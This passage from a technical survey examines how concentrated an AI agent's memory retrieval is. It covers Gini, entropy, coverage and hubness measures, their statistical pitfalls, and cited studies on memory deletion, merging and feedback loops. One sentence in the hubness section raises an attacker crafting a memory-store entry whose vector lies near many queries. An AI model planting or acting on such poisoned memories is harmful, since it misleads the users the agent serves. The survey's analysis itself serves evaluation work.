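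MemX has a separate access counter for occasions when a user or program opens an entry directly, for example to check it. Both counters could feed into the ranking, which partly depends on how recently and how often an entry came up. Sun shows the difference with two hypothetical entries that are otherwise equal:

| | Entry A | Entry B |
|---|---|---|
| Accesses | 50, the last 1 day ago | 3, the last 30 days ago |
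| Retrievals | 2, the last 15 days ago | 25, the last 1 day ago |
| Score based on accesses | 0.659 | 0.527 |
| Score based on retrievals | 0.577 | 0.656 |

MemX ranks by retrievals, so it places entry B above entry A. If it ranked by accesses, a user who kept opening entry A to edit it would push it into the agent's prompts. Sun's claim that the retrieval counter reflects how often a memory has been useful in search seems too strong, because MemX, as Sun acknowledges, does not record whether the agent used what the search returned. Ranking by this counter is also a form of retrieval reinforcement.

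Simple systems place everything they retrieve in the model's context. Others retrieve a large unit, such as a whole past conversation, and show the model only some of it. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) measured the difference on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long multi-session conversations. For 68.8% of the questions, the baseline system's retrieved material covered every conversation turn that the answer depended on, but the model could see all of those turns for only 16.2% of the questions.

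An agent's use of a memory is the hardest event to observe. In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) gave agents tasks such as issuing a refund of an amount agreed in an earlier session. In the hardest tasks, the user had since changed the amount or another detail, and the agent needed the latest value to succeed. Embedding retrieval returned the correct value in 55 episodes, but the agent acted on it in 30 and ignored it in the other 25. Old and new values often appeared together without dates, and agents sometimes chose the old one. Both entries would count equally in a retrieval log, whichever one the agent used.

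The researchers detected use by searching for the correct value in the agent's tool calls. A human checked 100 cases and agreed with the automatic result in 93. In the other seven, the agent had used the value in a form that the search missed, so 25 of 55 may be a slight overestimate. The search also works only for entries that contain a specific value. An entry such as "the user prefers cautious advice" could affect every answer without leaving a traceable word.

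A memory can affect an agent's reasoning even when the agent clearly fails to act on it. In a side test, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 was given the full record of past sessions. It sometimes quoted the remembered refund amount but declined to pay it, saying that only the user's own claims supported the change.

### Judging an entry that never comes up

Some recent memory systems estimate how much each entry helps and delete the least helpful ones. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, show why this goes wrong for entries that the system never retrieves. They write the utility of a memory *m* for a query *q* as a product:

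*U*(*m* | *q*) = *P*(*m* ∈ *R* | *q*) × *U*_R(*m* | *q*)

The first factor is the probability that the retrieved set *R* includes the memory. The second is how much the result improves when the memory is included in the prompt, with the number of entries held constant.

Suppose retrieving a passport entry would raise the chance of a correct answer by 0.6. The entry's utility is that gain multiplied by the fraction of the time the system retrieves it. If the system retrieves it half the time, its utility is 0.3. If the system never retrieves it, its utility is 0, the same as for a worthless entry that is always retrieved. One can test an entry by running the agent with and without it in the store, but if the entry is never retrieved, the two prompts are identical. The test then returns zero however many times one repeats it, and the entry would be classified as useless under a deletion rule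 based on that result.

In one of their cases, the question was which streaming service a user had started using most recently. The answer was Disney+, and a memory needed to answer it mentioned a documentary the user had seen there during a free trial the month before. That memory ranked 23rd of 458, too low for a prompt that held six memories. In 90 runs with random deletions from the store, the retrieved set never changed, and the memory's estimated utility was exactly zero. When the researchers forced the memory into six prompts, the answer score rose by an estimated 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard error was 0.33, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

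On LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories, the system never retrieved 61 of the 113 required memories (54%) in the runs for their question. On LoCoMo, the same was true of 67% of 359 pairs, each made up of a question and a memory it required. These misses hurt accuracy because the LongMemEval questions needed several memories together. The share of correct answers stayed near 0.2 until the system had retrieved all the required memories, then rose to 0.73.

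Behnam and Wang checked whether an entry came up for the question that needed it, so their figures don't measure coverage in the sense used above, which counts an entry as soon as any query retrieves it. A store could have 90% coverage and still fail to return the right entry for most of its users' questions.

Retrieving a few more entries would not solve the problem. The researchers also tested Mem0, a deployed memory system that returned 20 memories per query. The 18 required memories that it never retrieved had a median rank of 139 among 291, close to what random ordering would give. Recovering half of them would have required retrieving 138 memories per query, and recovering 90% would have required 286, nearly the whole store.

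Behnam and Wang's remedy is to reserve some places in the prompt for randomly chosen entries. In their main experiment, the ranking filled four of six places and a random draw from a pool of about 32 entries filled the other two. The 90 runs provided 180 random places, so each entry in the pool got five or six. An entry's usefulness is then the average result with it in the prompt minus the average result without it.

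The method made required memories easier to tell from the rest. With random places in the prompt, a randomly chosen required memory had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen non-required one 66% of the time. When the researchers randomised only the store, the figure was 54%, barely better than chance. The average answer score fell from 0.223 to 0.197, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The decline came mainly from two questions that ordinary retrieval had already answered well.

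The researchers made sure that the pool contained the required memories, which a real agent could not do. None of the practical ways of choosing a pool that they tried came close to this. Sampling the whole store instead takes a long time. With two random places per prompt, it would take 12,500 prompts to show each of 5,000 entries five times. A memory's usefulness for one question also poorly predicted its usefulness for others, so Behnam and Wang do not recommend using their estimates to decide what to delete. Deleting the least accessed entries removed required memories at no more than about a tenth of the rate expected by chance, because required memories tended to be used more than typical ones. The danger is mainly in systems that delete entries by estimated usefulness.

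Entries at the top of the distribution pose the reverse problem. For a question about how many babies a user's friends and family had had, a memory about newborn twins ranked third of 494 and appeared in all 90 runs. Because no run lacked it, the method could not estimate its usefulness. Similarly, one of Agent A's entries in the previous section appeared in all 50 prompts. An auditor can't tell from the log whether that entry helps, does harm or makes no difference, and would have to leave it out of some prompts to find out.

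## When do these numbers mislead?

The Gini coefficient, entropy and coverage depend on which entries an agent prefers, but also on the size of the store, the number of queries and the value of *k*. A score can therefore look alarming or reassuring for reasons other than the agent's preferences.

### The scores a store can reach

Textbooks give the Gini coefficient a range of 0 to 1, but a memory system can't reach 1 and often can't reach 0. Each query retrieves *k* different entries, so recall is most concentrated when the same *k* entries fill every prompt. The Lorenz curve then stays at zero for the first *n* − *k* entries and rises in a straight line over the last *k*. The area under it is a triangle with base *k*/*n* and height 1, which gives

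*G*_max = (1/2 − *k*/(2*n*)) / (1/2) = 1 − *k*/*n*

For the ten-entry store with *k* = 2, the highest possible coefficient is 0.8, so its coefficient of 0.544 is 68% of the maximum. If the developer raised *k* to 5, the maximum would fall to 0.5, and the coefficient would have to drop even if the agent recalled the same five entries every time.

The lower limit matters when the log is short. If there are fewer retrievals than entries, the most even outcome is one retrieval each for some entries and none for the rest. With *R* retrievals in all,

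*G*_min = 1 − *R*/*n*

After 50 queries with *k* = 2 in a 5,000-entry store, the Gini coefficient must lie between 0.98 and 0.9996, whichever entries the agent retrieves. Even when retrievals outnumber entries, the minimum is above 0 unless the number of retrievals is a multiple of the number of entries.

Rampisela and colleagues derived these limits in their study of eight measures for recommender systems, and found at least one flaw in each. Their main correction subtracts the lowest attainable score and divides by the attainable range. The table shows the corrected scores for the ten-entry store. The last three are subtracted from 1 so that a higher number always means more concentration.

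| Measure | Score | Attainable range | Rescaled (1 = most concentrated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.544 | 0 to 0.8 | 0.68 |
| Entropy | 2.56 bits | 1 to 3.32 bits | 0.33 |
| Coverage | 90% | 20% to 100% | 0.13 |
| Jain's index | 0.44 | 0.2 to 1 | 0.71 |

Even after rescaling, the scores for the same store range from 0.13 to 0.71. Rampisela and colleagues warn against calling a system fair or unfair based on such a score alone.

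The correction made little difference on the paper's own data. It lowered the Gini coefficient from 0.8848 to 0.8836 for one recommender choosing ten items from a catalogue of 2,823, and it never changed the ranking of systems tested on the same data. The paper therefore recommends the original measures for comparing systems and the corrected ones for judging a single system. Memory stores need the correction more often, because some are small and *n*, *k* and the number of queries can all change between audits.

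Other flaws have no such simple repair:

- Coverage ignores how often an item appears, so Rampisela and colleagues suggest using Jain's index instead where that matters.
- A stricter relative of coverage counts the items that receive at least an equal share of the recommendations, rounded down. When there are fewer recommendations than items, that share rounds to zero, every item qualifies and the score is always perfect.
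- A Gini coefficient of exposure has awkward limits because the places in a list have unequal weights. With three items, all shown to two users, it can only fall between 0.037 and 0.156. Rampisela and colleagues found no general formula for the minimum when recommendations outnumber items.

The limits also don't account for relevance. A memory system could reach a Gini coefficient of 0 by retrieving useless entries in rotation. *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) offers a better standard of comparison. Its algorithm finds the most relevant recommendations possible for a dataset, then makes them gradually more even and records the best relevance available at each stage. A system's score is its distance from a chosen point on the resulting curve. The same approach would show how evenly an agent could recall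 its memories without leaving out useful ones, but it needs labels showing which entries are relevant to each query.

In *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Rampisela (2025) found that some single measures combining evenness and relevance stay close to 0, supposedly the fairest score, even for the least fair recommendations.

### Unevenness by chance

Random retrieval gives entries unequal counts. Suppose a store has 100 entries and the agent makes 100 retrievals uniformly at random. About 37 entries will never be retrieved, 37 will be retrieved once, 18 twice, and eight three or more times. The Gini coefficient of these counts is about 0.52, even though every entry was equally likely to be retrieved.

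Counts of this kind approximately follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for events that occur independently at a constant average rate. Let λ be the average number of retrievals per entry. The expected absolute difference between two independent Poisson counts is 2λe^(−2λ)[I₀(2λ) + I₁(2λ)], where I₀ and I₁ are modified Bessel functions, which most statistical software can compute. Dividing by twice the mean gives the Gini coefficient:

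*G* = e^(−2λ)[I₀(2λ) + I₁(2λ)]

Vila and Saulo (2025) reach the same expression in *On the bias of the Gini estimator* by summing *F*(1 − *F*) over the possible counts and dividing by the mean, where *F* is the probability of a count no higher than the given one. For λ = 1, both methods give 0.524. The next table shows what random retrieval would produce in a large store.

| Average retrievals per entry | Gini coefficient | Top-10% share | Coverage | Order-1 effective number, as % of store |
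|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 100% | 10% | 9% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 30% | 63% | 56% |
| 10 | 0.18 | 16% | over 99.9% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.06 | 12% | 100% | over 99% |

For large λ the coefficient is close to 1/√(πλ), so halving it takes four times as many retrievals. The ten-entry store averages ten retrievals per entry. Its expected coefficient under random retrieval is about 0.15, a little below the table's figure because the store is small and a query can't retrieve the same entry twice. The actual coefficient, 0.544, is far too high to be due to chance. In a store of 1,000 entries with 1,000 retrievals, 0.544 would be only slightly above the value expected under random retrieval.

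Criminologists face this problem when they measure whether crime is concentrated on a few victims or streets. In *Is crime concentrated or are we simply using the wrong metrics?*, Prieto Curiel (2019) simulated 10,000 populations in which everyone ran the same risk and only the overall crime rate varied. As crime became rarer, the Gini coefficient rose, until the top 10% of people suffered all the crime. Prieto Curiel concluded that the usual measures mostly reflect how rare crime is. An agent's memory retrievals would likewise look more concentrated in a month with few retrievals, even if the retrieval system had not changed.

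One attempted fix in criminology replaces the population with the number of crimes when there are fewer crimes than people. This modified Gini coefficient falls as crime becomes rarer, whereas the original rises. In a large store, rescaling the coefficient to its attainable limits, as Rampisela and colleagues do, gives almost the same result. Random retrieval then scores 0.09 at λ = 0.1, 0.52 at λ = 1 and 0.18 at λ = 10. The rescaled score measures how far a store is from its limits, but it doesn't remove the effect of chance.

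The measure that did best in Prieto Curiel's simulations was the Gini coefficient of people's underlying risks, estimated from the counts by assuming that people fall into groups with different risks. It stayed near zero at every crime rate, though with some noise. For agent memory, simulating random retrieval with the same number of entries and queries is probably simpler, and the result could be the baseline for an alarm rule.

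The estimators are also biased. The usual Gini formula includes comparisons of each entry with itself, which multiplies the result by (*n* − 1)/*n*. This makes it 10% too low for ten entries, but the error is negligible for thousands. Vila and Saulo showed that a version without this fault is still biased for Poisson counts, and proposed subtracting an estimate of the bias. In simulations with 25 to 100 counts, this reduced the bias but barely changed the typical size of the error. Their correction estimates the inequality of the counts rather than of the underlying preferences, so it would still give about 0.52 for random retrieval at λ = 1.

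Entropy estimated from a sample is too low on average, as *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) proves. The shortfall is about (*K* − 1)/(2*N*) in natural-log units, where *K* is the number of possible categories and *N* is the sample size. The Miller–Madow correction adds this amount back. For the ten-entry store, the correction is 9/200 = 0.045, or 0.065 bits, which raises the entropy from 2.56 to 2.63 bits.

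The correction fails when data are sparse. *The Harmonic Entropy Estimator* (2025) distinguishes a version that uses the known number of categories from one that uses only the number observed. In a 5,000-entry store with 100 retrievals, the first version adds 36 bits, although the entropy can't exceed 12.3 bits. The second adds at most 0.7 bits, so even perfectly random retrieval would score no more than about 7.4 bits and look highly concentrated.

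*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) reports a similar failure in estimates of the information that two variables share in neural networks. The Miller–Madow correction changed the estimate by 0.1 bits on average when samples were plentiful. In the sparsest data, it subtracted 3.7 bits on average and produced negative values, which are impossible. Three more sophisticated corrections also failed there, but their results looked plausible and so were more likely to mislead.

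### A growing store

Differences in entry age alone can produce a high Gini coefficient, because agents keep writing new entries and newer entries have had less time to be retrieved.

Early entries collect more retrievals even when each retrieval is equally likely to pick any entry then in the store, because they are available for longer and the store at first holds few other entries. If the agent also starts with an empty store, adds entries at a steady pace and handles a constant number of queries per day, an entry's expected count is proportional to ln(*n*/*m*), where *n* is the final size of the store and *m* was its size when the agent wrote the entry. An entry written when the store was at a tenth of its final size is therefore expected to get more than three times as many retrievals as one written at the halfway point.

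These counts have a Gini coefficient of 0.5 when there are enough queries to make chance negligible, and the top 10% of entries receive 33% of retrievals. If the number of queries grew in step with the store, so that each entry kept a constant rate of retrieval, the coefficient would be 1/3. In both cases, the system does not favour any entry once it is in the store.

An auditor can correct for age by dividing an entry's retrieval count by the count expected under even selection. The expected count is the sum of *k*/*n*ₜ over all queries since the agent wrote the entry, where *n*ₜ is the size of the store at query *t*. In the ten-entry store, the ninth entry has two retrievals against an average of ten. But if the agent wrote it just before the last ten of the 50 queries and the store had ten entries from then on, its expected count is 10 × 2/10 = 2, which matches its actual count.

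Using a shorter period reduces differences in age between entries, but it leaves fewer retrievals per entry, so chance has more effect. Rampisela and colleagues mention the wait between an item's introduction and its first recommendation as an aspect of fairness that their measures leave out. In a memory store, measuring that wait would help separate new entries from those the system consistently passes over.

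Deleting rarely retrieved entries raises coverage and usually lowers the Gini coefficient, even if the agent's prompts stay exactly the same.

### Merged, duplicated and rewritten entries

All the measures take the list of entries as given, but many agents reorganise their own memories. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, recorded an extreme case in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as cooling an object and putting it on a table. A small model, GPT-5-nano, repeatedly rewrote a memory of up to 50 lessons as new records of completed tasks arrived.

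After step 168, the memory held 50 lessons with 48,506 characters in total. At step 169, the model merged them all into one entry of 1,960 characters, a ten-step procedure for every type of task. It reduced the instructions for cleaning, cooling and heating to a few words each. Zhang and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3.5 model on 48 tasks, once for each combination:

| Model | Tasks solved without memory | With 50 lessons | With the merged entry |
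|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 15 | 35 | 29 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15 | 36 | 26 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 19 | 37 | 24 |

The merged entry was still better than no memory, but each model lost between 6 and 13 successes in a single step. An auditor who watched only the Gini coefficient and coverage would have missed the collapse. The test agents had the entire memory in every prompt, so all entries were used equally before and after the merge, and the Gini coefficient stayed at 0 and coverage at 100%. The top-1 share, however, rose from 2% to 100%, and the effective number fell from 50 to 1.

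Smaller mergers can raise or lower the Gini coefficient. If the second and third entries in the ten-entry store were merged, and had never appeared in the same prompt, the new entry would have 32 retrievals and the coefficient would rise from 0.544 to 0.582. Merging the sixth to ninth entries, again assuming that no two had appeared in the same prompt, would lower it to 0.44. If the merged text preserved everything useful, neither merger would affect what the agent can recall. The number of entries and their total length are therefore worth logging alongside the measures, since a sudden drop in either would reveal a merger.

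Duplicates hide concentration by dividing one memory's retrievals among several entries. In a related run by Zhang and colleagues, the memory had 42 distinct lessons at step 20. By step 200 it had 38 entries. Two were identical, and 21 began with nearly the same advice to light objects with a desk lamp, which applied to only 8 of the 48 test tasks. Each entry made up just 2.6% of what the agents recalled, but the lamp entries together made up 55%. Meanwhile, the smallest model went from solving 35 tasks to solving 15, the same number as without memory.

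Near-identical entries tend to rank next to each other, so they can take several of the fixed *k* places in the same prompt. An auditor can group them for measurement without changing the store, for instance by counting entries above some cosine similarity as one. The result depends on the cut-off, so it makes sense to report figures with and without grouping. Similar wording is also an imperfect measure of influence, because entries on different topics can serve the same aim.

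Rewriting an entry makes its count misleading if the content changes but the identifier and counter stay the same. Zhang and colleagues traced the top-ranked lesson in ExpeL, a system that keeps a vote count for each lesson. The lesson began with 28 votes as specific advice on examining one object with another. By step 80 it had become a general planning tip with 46 votes, and by step 200 it had 99 votes and was little more than advice to choose actions that advance the current goal. Editing a lesson added a vote, and the system never reset the count when an edit replaced the idea. A retrieval counter attached to a permanent identifier would have the same fault, so the log should record which version of the text each prompt contained.

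## How concentrated is agents' recall, and what makes a few memories dominate?

In the networks of states that Song and Cai simulated, the top 10% of an agent's memories received between 27% and 80% of all accesses, depending mainly on the size of the network. The agent stores each move between states as a memory and retrieves earlier ones to help predict where its next action will lead.

The six kinds of network, or graph, came in sizes of 100, 500 and 1,000 states. In some, connections are spread fairly evenly. Others consist of loosely linked clusters, and in "scale-free" networks a few states have most of the connections.

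### Agents that move at random

As a control, the agent first chose its moves at random rather than with a language model. Any concentration in these runs must therefore come from the graph, the retrieval rule or chance. The ranges below cover the six kinds of graph.

| States in the graph | Gini coefficient | Top-10% share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.40–0.61 | 27–50% |
| 500 | 0.75–0.81 | 75–80% |
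| 1,000 | 0.79–0.82 | 79–80% |

Some of this rise may be a small-sample effect, since a run of a given length leaves fewer visits per state in a larger graph, and Song and Cai do not report how long the runs were. At the largest size, the coefficients were nearly the same for scale-free graphs (0.794) and even ones (0.793). This is surprising because, if moves are possible in both directions, a long random walk visits each state in proportion to its number of connections, so scale-free graphs should produce much more concentration.

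A second set of runs compared retrieval rules. "Frequency" retrieval favours records that the agent has used often, while "uniform" retrieval does not.

| Retrieval rule | Gini, scale-free graph | Gini, clustered graph | Gini, mixed graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0.350 | 0.333 | 0.292 |
| Recency | 0.584 | 0.472 | 0.358 |
| Uniform | 0.595 | 0.468 | 0.351 |
| Frequency | 0.633 | 0.500 | 0.435 |

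On the scale-free graph, adding uniform retrieval alone accounts for 0.245 of the total rise of 0.283. Song and Cai conclude that retrieving a limited number of records is enough to concentrate access, even without a preference for popular ones. The mixed graph fits that conclusion less well, because more than half of its rise came from the preference for frequently used records. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be unreliable.

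It isn't clear what these counts include. Song and Cai formally define them as visits to states, but a random walk doesn't depend on what the agent recalls, so switching retrieval off should leave the visits unchanged. The counts did change, so they presumably include retrievals too. In either case, the counts are per state, and the agent may store several transitions for the same state. A state with 40 accesses might have one record that was accessed 40 times or ten records that were accessed four times each. The counts are therefore only a rough guide to each entry's share of retrievals.

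### Agents that a language model steers

In other runs, a language model chose the moves. In the direct comparison, access was less concentrated under the language model than under random walks, with the top 10% of memories receiving 43.8% of accesses rather than 47.7%.

Among the most used memories, the distribution of visits had a different shape under each policy. Song and Cai found that the language model's counts were compatible with a truncated power law, in which the number of states with at least *x* visits falls as a fixed power of *x* up to a point and then falls faster. The fitted exponent on a scale-free graph was about 2.35, which means that, before the faster decline, raising the threshold *x* tenfold leaves about 1/22 as many states. The random-walk counts were closer to a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the counts follow a bell curve.

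The evidence for this difference is moderate. Two of three runs on scale-free graphs passed the test of fit, and the third narrowly failed. Clustered graphs also passed, as did exponential graphs (in which the number of states falls off exponentially as connections increase), but the graph with uniform connections failed. A pass means only that the data do not contradict the curve, and other curves might fit as well. The contrast with random walks also rests partly on a stricter test, because the main random-walk result is that none of 54 combinations fitted a *pure* power law.

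The shape of the tail is probably of little use to an auditor. Song and Cai accept a fit only if at least 100 memories lie in the tail, which rules out small stores, and a good fit wouldn't identify which memories dominate. It is more useful to know that a random walk can match or exceed a language model's top-10% share, which makes a high share weak evidence that a model has developed a fixation on something.

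### Errors on rarely visited states

Song and Cai also measured "tail error", the fraction of wrong predictions on visits to the less visited half of the states. It was 0.948 with a graph-based memory, their main comparison, and 0.778 with their own memory controller. In a later test of the controller, the error was 0.214 over all visits and 0.805 over visits to the less visited half.

Their explanation is that rarely retrieved states get less space in the prompt, so errors accumulate. The results don't establish this. An agent that has seldom visited a state has few records of what happens there, however well it retrieves them. When the prompt contained the agent's full history, nothing depended on retrieval, yet the tail error was 1.000. (Those prompts averaged 3,601 tokens, compared with 156 for the controller, so their length may have caused trouble of its own.)

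Results from the controller even suggest that some concentration improves predictions about the states the agent visits least. The controller ranks memories by retrieval priority, keeps the top ones in full and summarises the others. The memory at rank *r* gets a share of the prompt space proportional to 1/*r*. With almost the same number of tokens, the error on these least-visited states (tail error) was 0.805 under this allocation, compared with 0.861 when every rank got equal space and 0.917 when the order was reversed.

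All of this was in artificial worlds with no users and no conversation. Real agents have at least three further reasons to recall some entries more than others: their tasks require those entries more often, the embedding model makes some entries easy to retrieve, and some scoring rules give entries a higher score if they have been retrieved before.

### Some memories are needed more often

*AgentIR* (Yuan, Zhang and Nazarian, 2026), a paper on fast search for agent memory, describes a customer-support agent on the 800th turn of a three-month engagement. In a single step, the agent may look up the last similar issue on the account, the last successful fix for an error code, and the user's name and preferences from the first session. Because the name is useful in almost every step and the fix only when the error returns, even a perfect retriever would return the name far more often.

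It is harder to say how skewed such demand is in practice. To see where the answers lie in LongMemEval's chat histories, Yuan and colleagues ranked the sessions in each history by age, on a scale from 0 (newest) to 1 (oldest). For questions about time, updated facts or several sessions at once, the median rank of the sessions needed was between 0.20 and 0.27. It would be about 0.5 if the questions drew evenly on the whole history.

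This is evidence of demand for recent records, which differs from demand for particular facts. Each LongMemEval question has its own history, so the benchmark can't show whether an agent would need the same memory repeatedly. Yuan and colleagues also use a pattern described as 80/20, but it is a setting in their synthetic speed test, not a measurement of real agents.

Demand for recent records need not produce lasting concentration. If an agent writes one entry after every query and always retrieves the two newest, nearly all of its store goes unused on any given day. Over a year, though, each entry is retrieved twice, so the Gini coefficient is close to 0. If the agent constantly needs the user's name, however, retrievals keep going to the same entry, and the concentration becomes clearer as the log gets longer. Comparing daily and yearly concentration can therefore help distinguish the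 two kinds of demand.

Software built around the tendency to recall recent memories can make older ones impossible to retrieve. *AgentIR* has an optional index that divides memories into seven-day blocks and searches the newest blocks first. In speed tests with nearly five million records, it searched at most four blocks and took 90 microseconds per query instead of 159 milliseconds. But with that limit, the index can't return an entry more than about four weeks old, however relevant it is. A user's name recorded only in the first session could not be retrieved by the second month. Yuan and colleagues recommend an ordinary index where queries do not favour recent records. Even in LongMemEval, half of the sessions needed to answer the questions were older than the newest 20–27% of the history.

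Their ranking formula favors recent entries less strongly, adding a small bonus that decays with an entry's age, mainly to break ties. It measures age from when the agent wrote the entry, so retrieving an entry does not reset its age, unlike in the simulated town of Park and colleagues.

### Hubs in the embedding space

Hubs come up often because their vectors lie near unusually many queries, including some that they do little to answer.

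The standard measure of hubness starts from a count. Let *N*ₖ(*x*) be the number of queries that have entry *x* among their *k* nearest neighbours. For a store that retrieves by similarity alone, this is the same as the retrieval count. Hubness is the skewness of these counts over all entries:

*S* = E[(*N*ₖ − μ)³] / σ³

where μ is the mean count and σ is the standard deviation. Munyampirwa, Lakshman and Coleman (2025), in *Down with the Hierarchy*, credit the measure to Radovanović and colleagues (2010), and apply it to neighbours of other stored vectors instead of queries. Skewness is 0 for a symmetrical distribution and positive when a few counts are far above the rest. The ten-entry store has a skewness of 1.74.

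*HypRAG* (Madhu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) measured hubness for 100,000 web passages and 6,980 queries, with *k* = 10. Its main proposal is to place texts in hyperbolic space, a curved space with much more room far from its centre than ordinary (Euclidean) space. It also varied the pooling, the way a model combines word vectors into one vector for the passage. The last two rows of this table are calculated for comparison.

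| Embedding | Passages never retrieved | Retrievals per retrieved passage | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, vector of one special token | 97.45% | 27.4 | 141.4 |
| Euclidean, average of all tokens | 74.30% | 2.7 | 71.3 |
| Hyperbolic, extra weight for tokens far from the centre | 61.60% | 1.8 | 17.0 |
| Random retrieval | 49.8% | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Most even retrieval possible | 30.2% | 1.0 | −0.9 |

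Part of the 97.45% was unavoidable because the queries could return at most 69,800 passages in total. At least 30.2% of the passages had to go unretrieved, and random retrieval would have missed about half. The figure also comes from a variant that Madhu and colleagues tested to show the effect of poor pooling. The Euclidean model, which is closer to what an agent would normally use, missed 74.30%.

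Every test used the same queries and passages, so the large differences between the first three rows must come from the embeddings. The embeddings in the first and third rows even have the same underlying design, but differ in pooling. Hubs can't explain all of the excess over random retrieval, however, because some passages are relevant to more queries than others.

Skewness is a poor substitute for the earlier measures of concentration. If the same ten passages had filled all 6,980 lists, retrieval would have been as concentrated as possible, but skewness would have been only about 100. It would have been higher, roughly 141, if only five passages had appeared in every list and the other five places had varied. Skewness is most sensitive to a very few extreme hubs, so it works best alongside a top share.

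Madhu and colleagues explain hubs as passages whose vectors lie near the centre of the cloud, fairly close to all the others. Munyampirwa and colleagues instead expect hubs at the extremes of the data. Both connect hubs to high-dimensional spaces, where distances between points become more alike and small differences in position can decide which neighbour is nearest.

Cosine similarity may reduce the problem for agents. Munyampirwa and colleagues counted how often searches visited each stored vector. The visits became more skewed under Euclidean distance as the number of dimensions grew, but they were not dramatically skewed under cosine similarity, even with 1,024 or 1,536 dimensions. This is indirect evidence about what reaches the prompt, because a vector visited during a search may not appear in the final results.

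An example in *HypRAG* shows what severe hubness might look like to a user. Someone asks about the Bixby guide, a tutorial described in a Samsung television manual. The embedding model GTE retrieves general passages on picture quality, a smart-home app and antenna connections, and the language model replies that the context does not mention the guide. Madhu and colleagues write that GTE retrieved the same generic passages for every query. That is hard to reconcile with GTE's average context-relevance score of 0.608 out of 1 on the manual dataset, so the example is better evidence that such failures occur than of how common they are.

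An agent's broadly worded entries might act like those generic passages. For example, "The user wants things done properly" is loosely related to almost any request. An attacker who can write to the store might also craft an entry whose vector is close to those of many likely queries.

### When retrieval feeds on itself

Retrieval reinforcement can concentrate recall even when all entries are equally useful. Suppose each query to a large store retrieves one entry, and an entry's chance of retrieval is proportional to one plus its retrieval count so far. This process is called a Pólya urn. After very many queries, the Gini coefficient of retrieval counts settles near 0.5, and the top 10% of entries receive about 33% of retrievals. Early chance retrievals determine which entries lead, so a second run would probably have different leaders.

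Those are the same figures as for the growing store in the previous section, where older entries had more time to collect retrievals. The two processes produce the same distribution of counts, so no measure based on counts can distinguish them. But the oldest entries lead in the growing store, while age makes no difference in the urn, so listing the leading entries with their dates would be more informative here than another coefficient.

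Real systems rank entries instead of drawing them at random, so the effect of a bonus for past retrieval depends on how similar the entries' scores are. A small bonus can decide every ranking between two entries that match the queries equally well, but do nothing for an entry that matches them badly. As a rough guide to the size of the effect, the frequency rule in the random-walk tests raised the Gini coefficient by 0.01 to 0.08 compared with uniform retrieval, depending on the kind of graph.

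#### Weights that follow demand

Some rules strengthen useful memories without forming a loop. *CAMeR* (Lai, 2026) gives each entry a weight between 0 and 1. Every weight falls by 1% each round, and an entry also gains 0.2 if a mixture of its cosine similarity to the query and the keywords they share exceeds a threshold. The system then ranks entries by weight multiplied by cosine similarity and retrieves the top five.

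Lai tested this on 76 invented memories in eight topic groups. Over 100 rounds, 37 queries concerned the most popular group, about the user's technical work, and none concerned a background group. By the end, the average weight was 0.779 for the technical memories and 0.483 for the background ones. A background memory would therefore need a cosine similarity about 1.6 times as high to outrank a technical one, for example 0.81 against 0.50.

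The gap mostly reflects the queries, though it resembles reinforcement. An entry gains weight whenever it matches a query, even if five others are put in the prompt instead, and its current weight doesn't affect whether it matches. An entry that never reaches the prompt can therefore gain as much weight as those that do. In a closed loop, only the entries that reach the prompt would gain weight.

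The gap in weights also depends on which groups are compared. It was just 0.039 between entries that had matched at least one query and entries that had matched none, probably because the second group included newer entries, whose weights had less time to fall. When Lai tried the system on 19 session summaries from LoCoMo, every query matched every summary and all the weights ended near 0.99, so no summary gained a meaningful advantage. The main test used one random seed and measured weights rather than retrieval shares, so it shows how such a rule could tilt the ranking but not how much it did.

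#### Credit for retrieved memories only

The system of Anand, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOIR*, does contain a loop. After each answer, it estimates how much every retrieved entry contributed, by the fraction of the entry's words that appear in the answer. It then raises the entry's importance, up to a maximum of 1:

gain in importance = 0.3 × (fraction of words in the answer) / (rank + 1)

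If half of an entry's words appear in the answer, its importance rises by 0.075 when it ranks first but only 0.025 when it ranks fifth. After 14 such retrievals in first place, the entry would reach the maximum importance of 1, which would roughly double the similarity part of its score. An entry outside the top five gains nothing, however useful it would have been, and this feedback never lowers an entry's importance.

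Anand and colleagues recognised that this could lock in early favourites, so they added a bonus for entries that the system has seldom retrieved:

bonus = 0.05 × √(ln(1 + *t*) / (1 + *n*))

where *t* is the number of queries so far and *n* is the entry's retrieval count. After 190 queries, which is about the number per conversation in their test, an entry with no retrievals gets a bonus of 0.115 and an entry with 40 gets 0.018. The difference of about 0.1 can lift an unused entry past a close rival, but it will rarely overcome an importance near 1.

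The test used 1,905 LoCoMo questions about ten long conversations. Without feedback, the system's recall (the share of required memories that appeared in the top five) was 58.82%.

| Version | Change in recall (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback alone | +0.42 | −0.12 to +0.96 |
| Feedback and bonus | +1.13 | +0.21 to +2.05 |
| Feedback after confident answers only, and bonus | +1.50 | +0.41 to +2.59 |

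Feedback alone did not produce a statistically significant gain, while feedback with the bonus did. These results are consistent with the bonus breaking a harmful lock-in loop, but do not demonstrate it. The intervals overlap a good deal, and Anand and colleagues did not directly test the 0.71-point difference between the first two versions. They also did not measure retrieval concentration, and they report no version with the bonus but without feedback, so the bonus might have helped just as much in a system with no loop to break.

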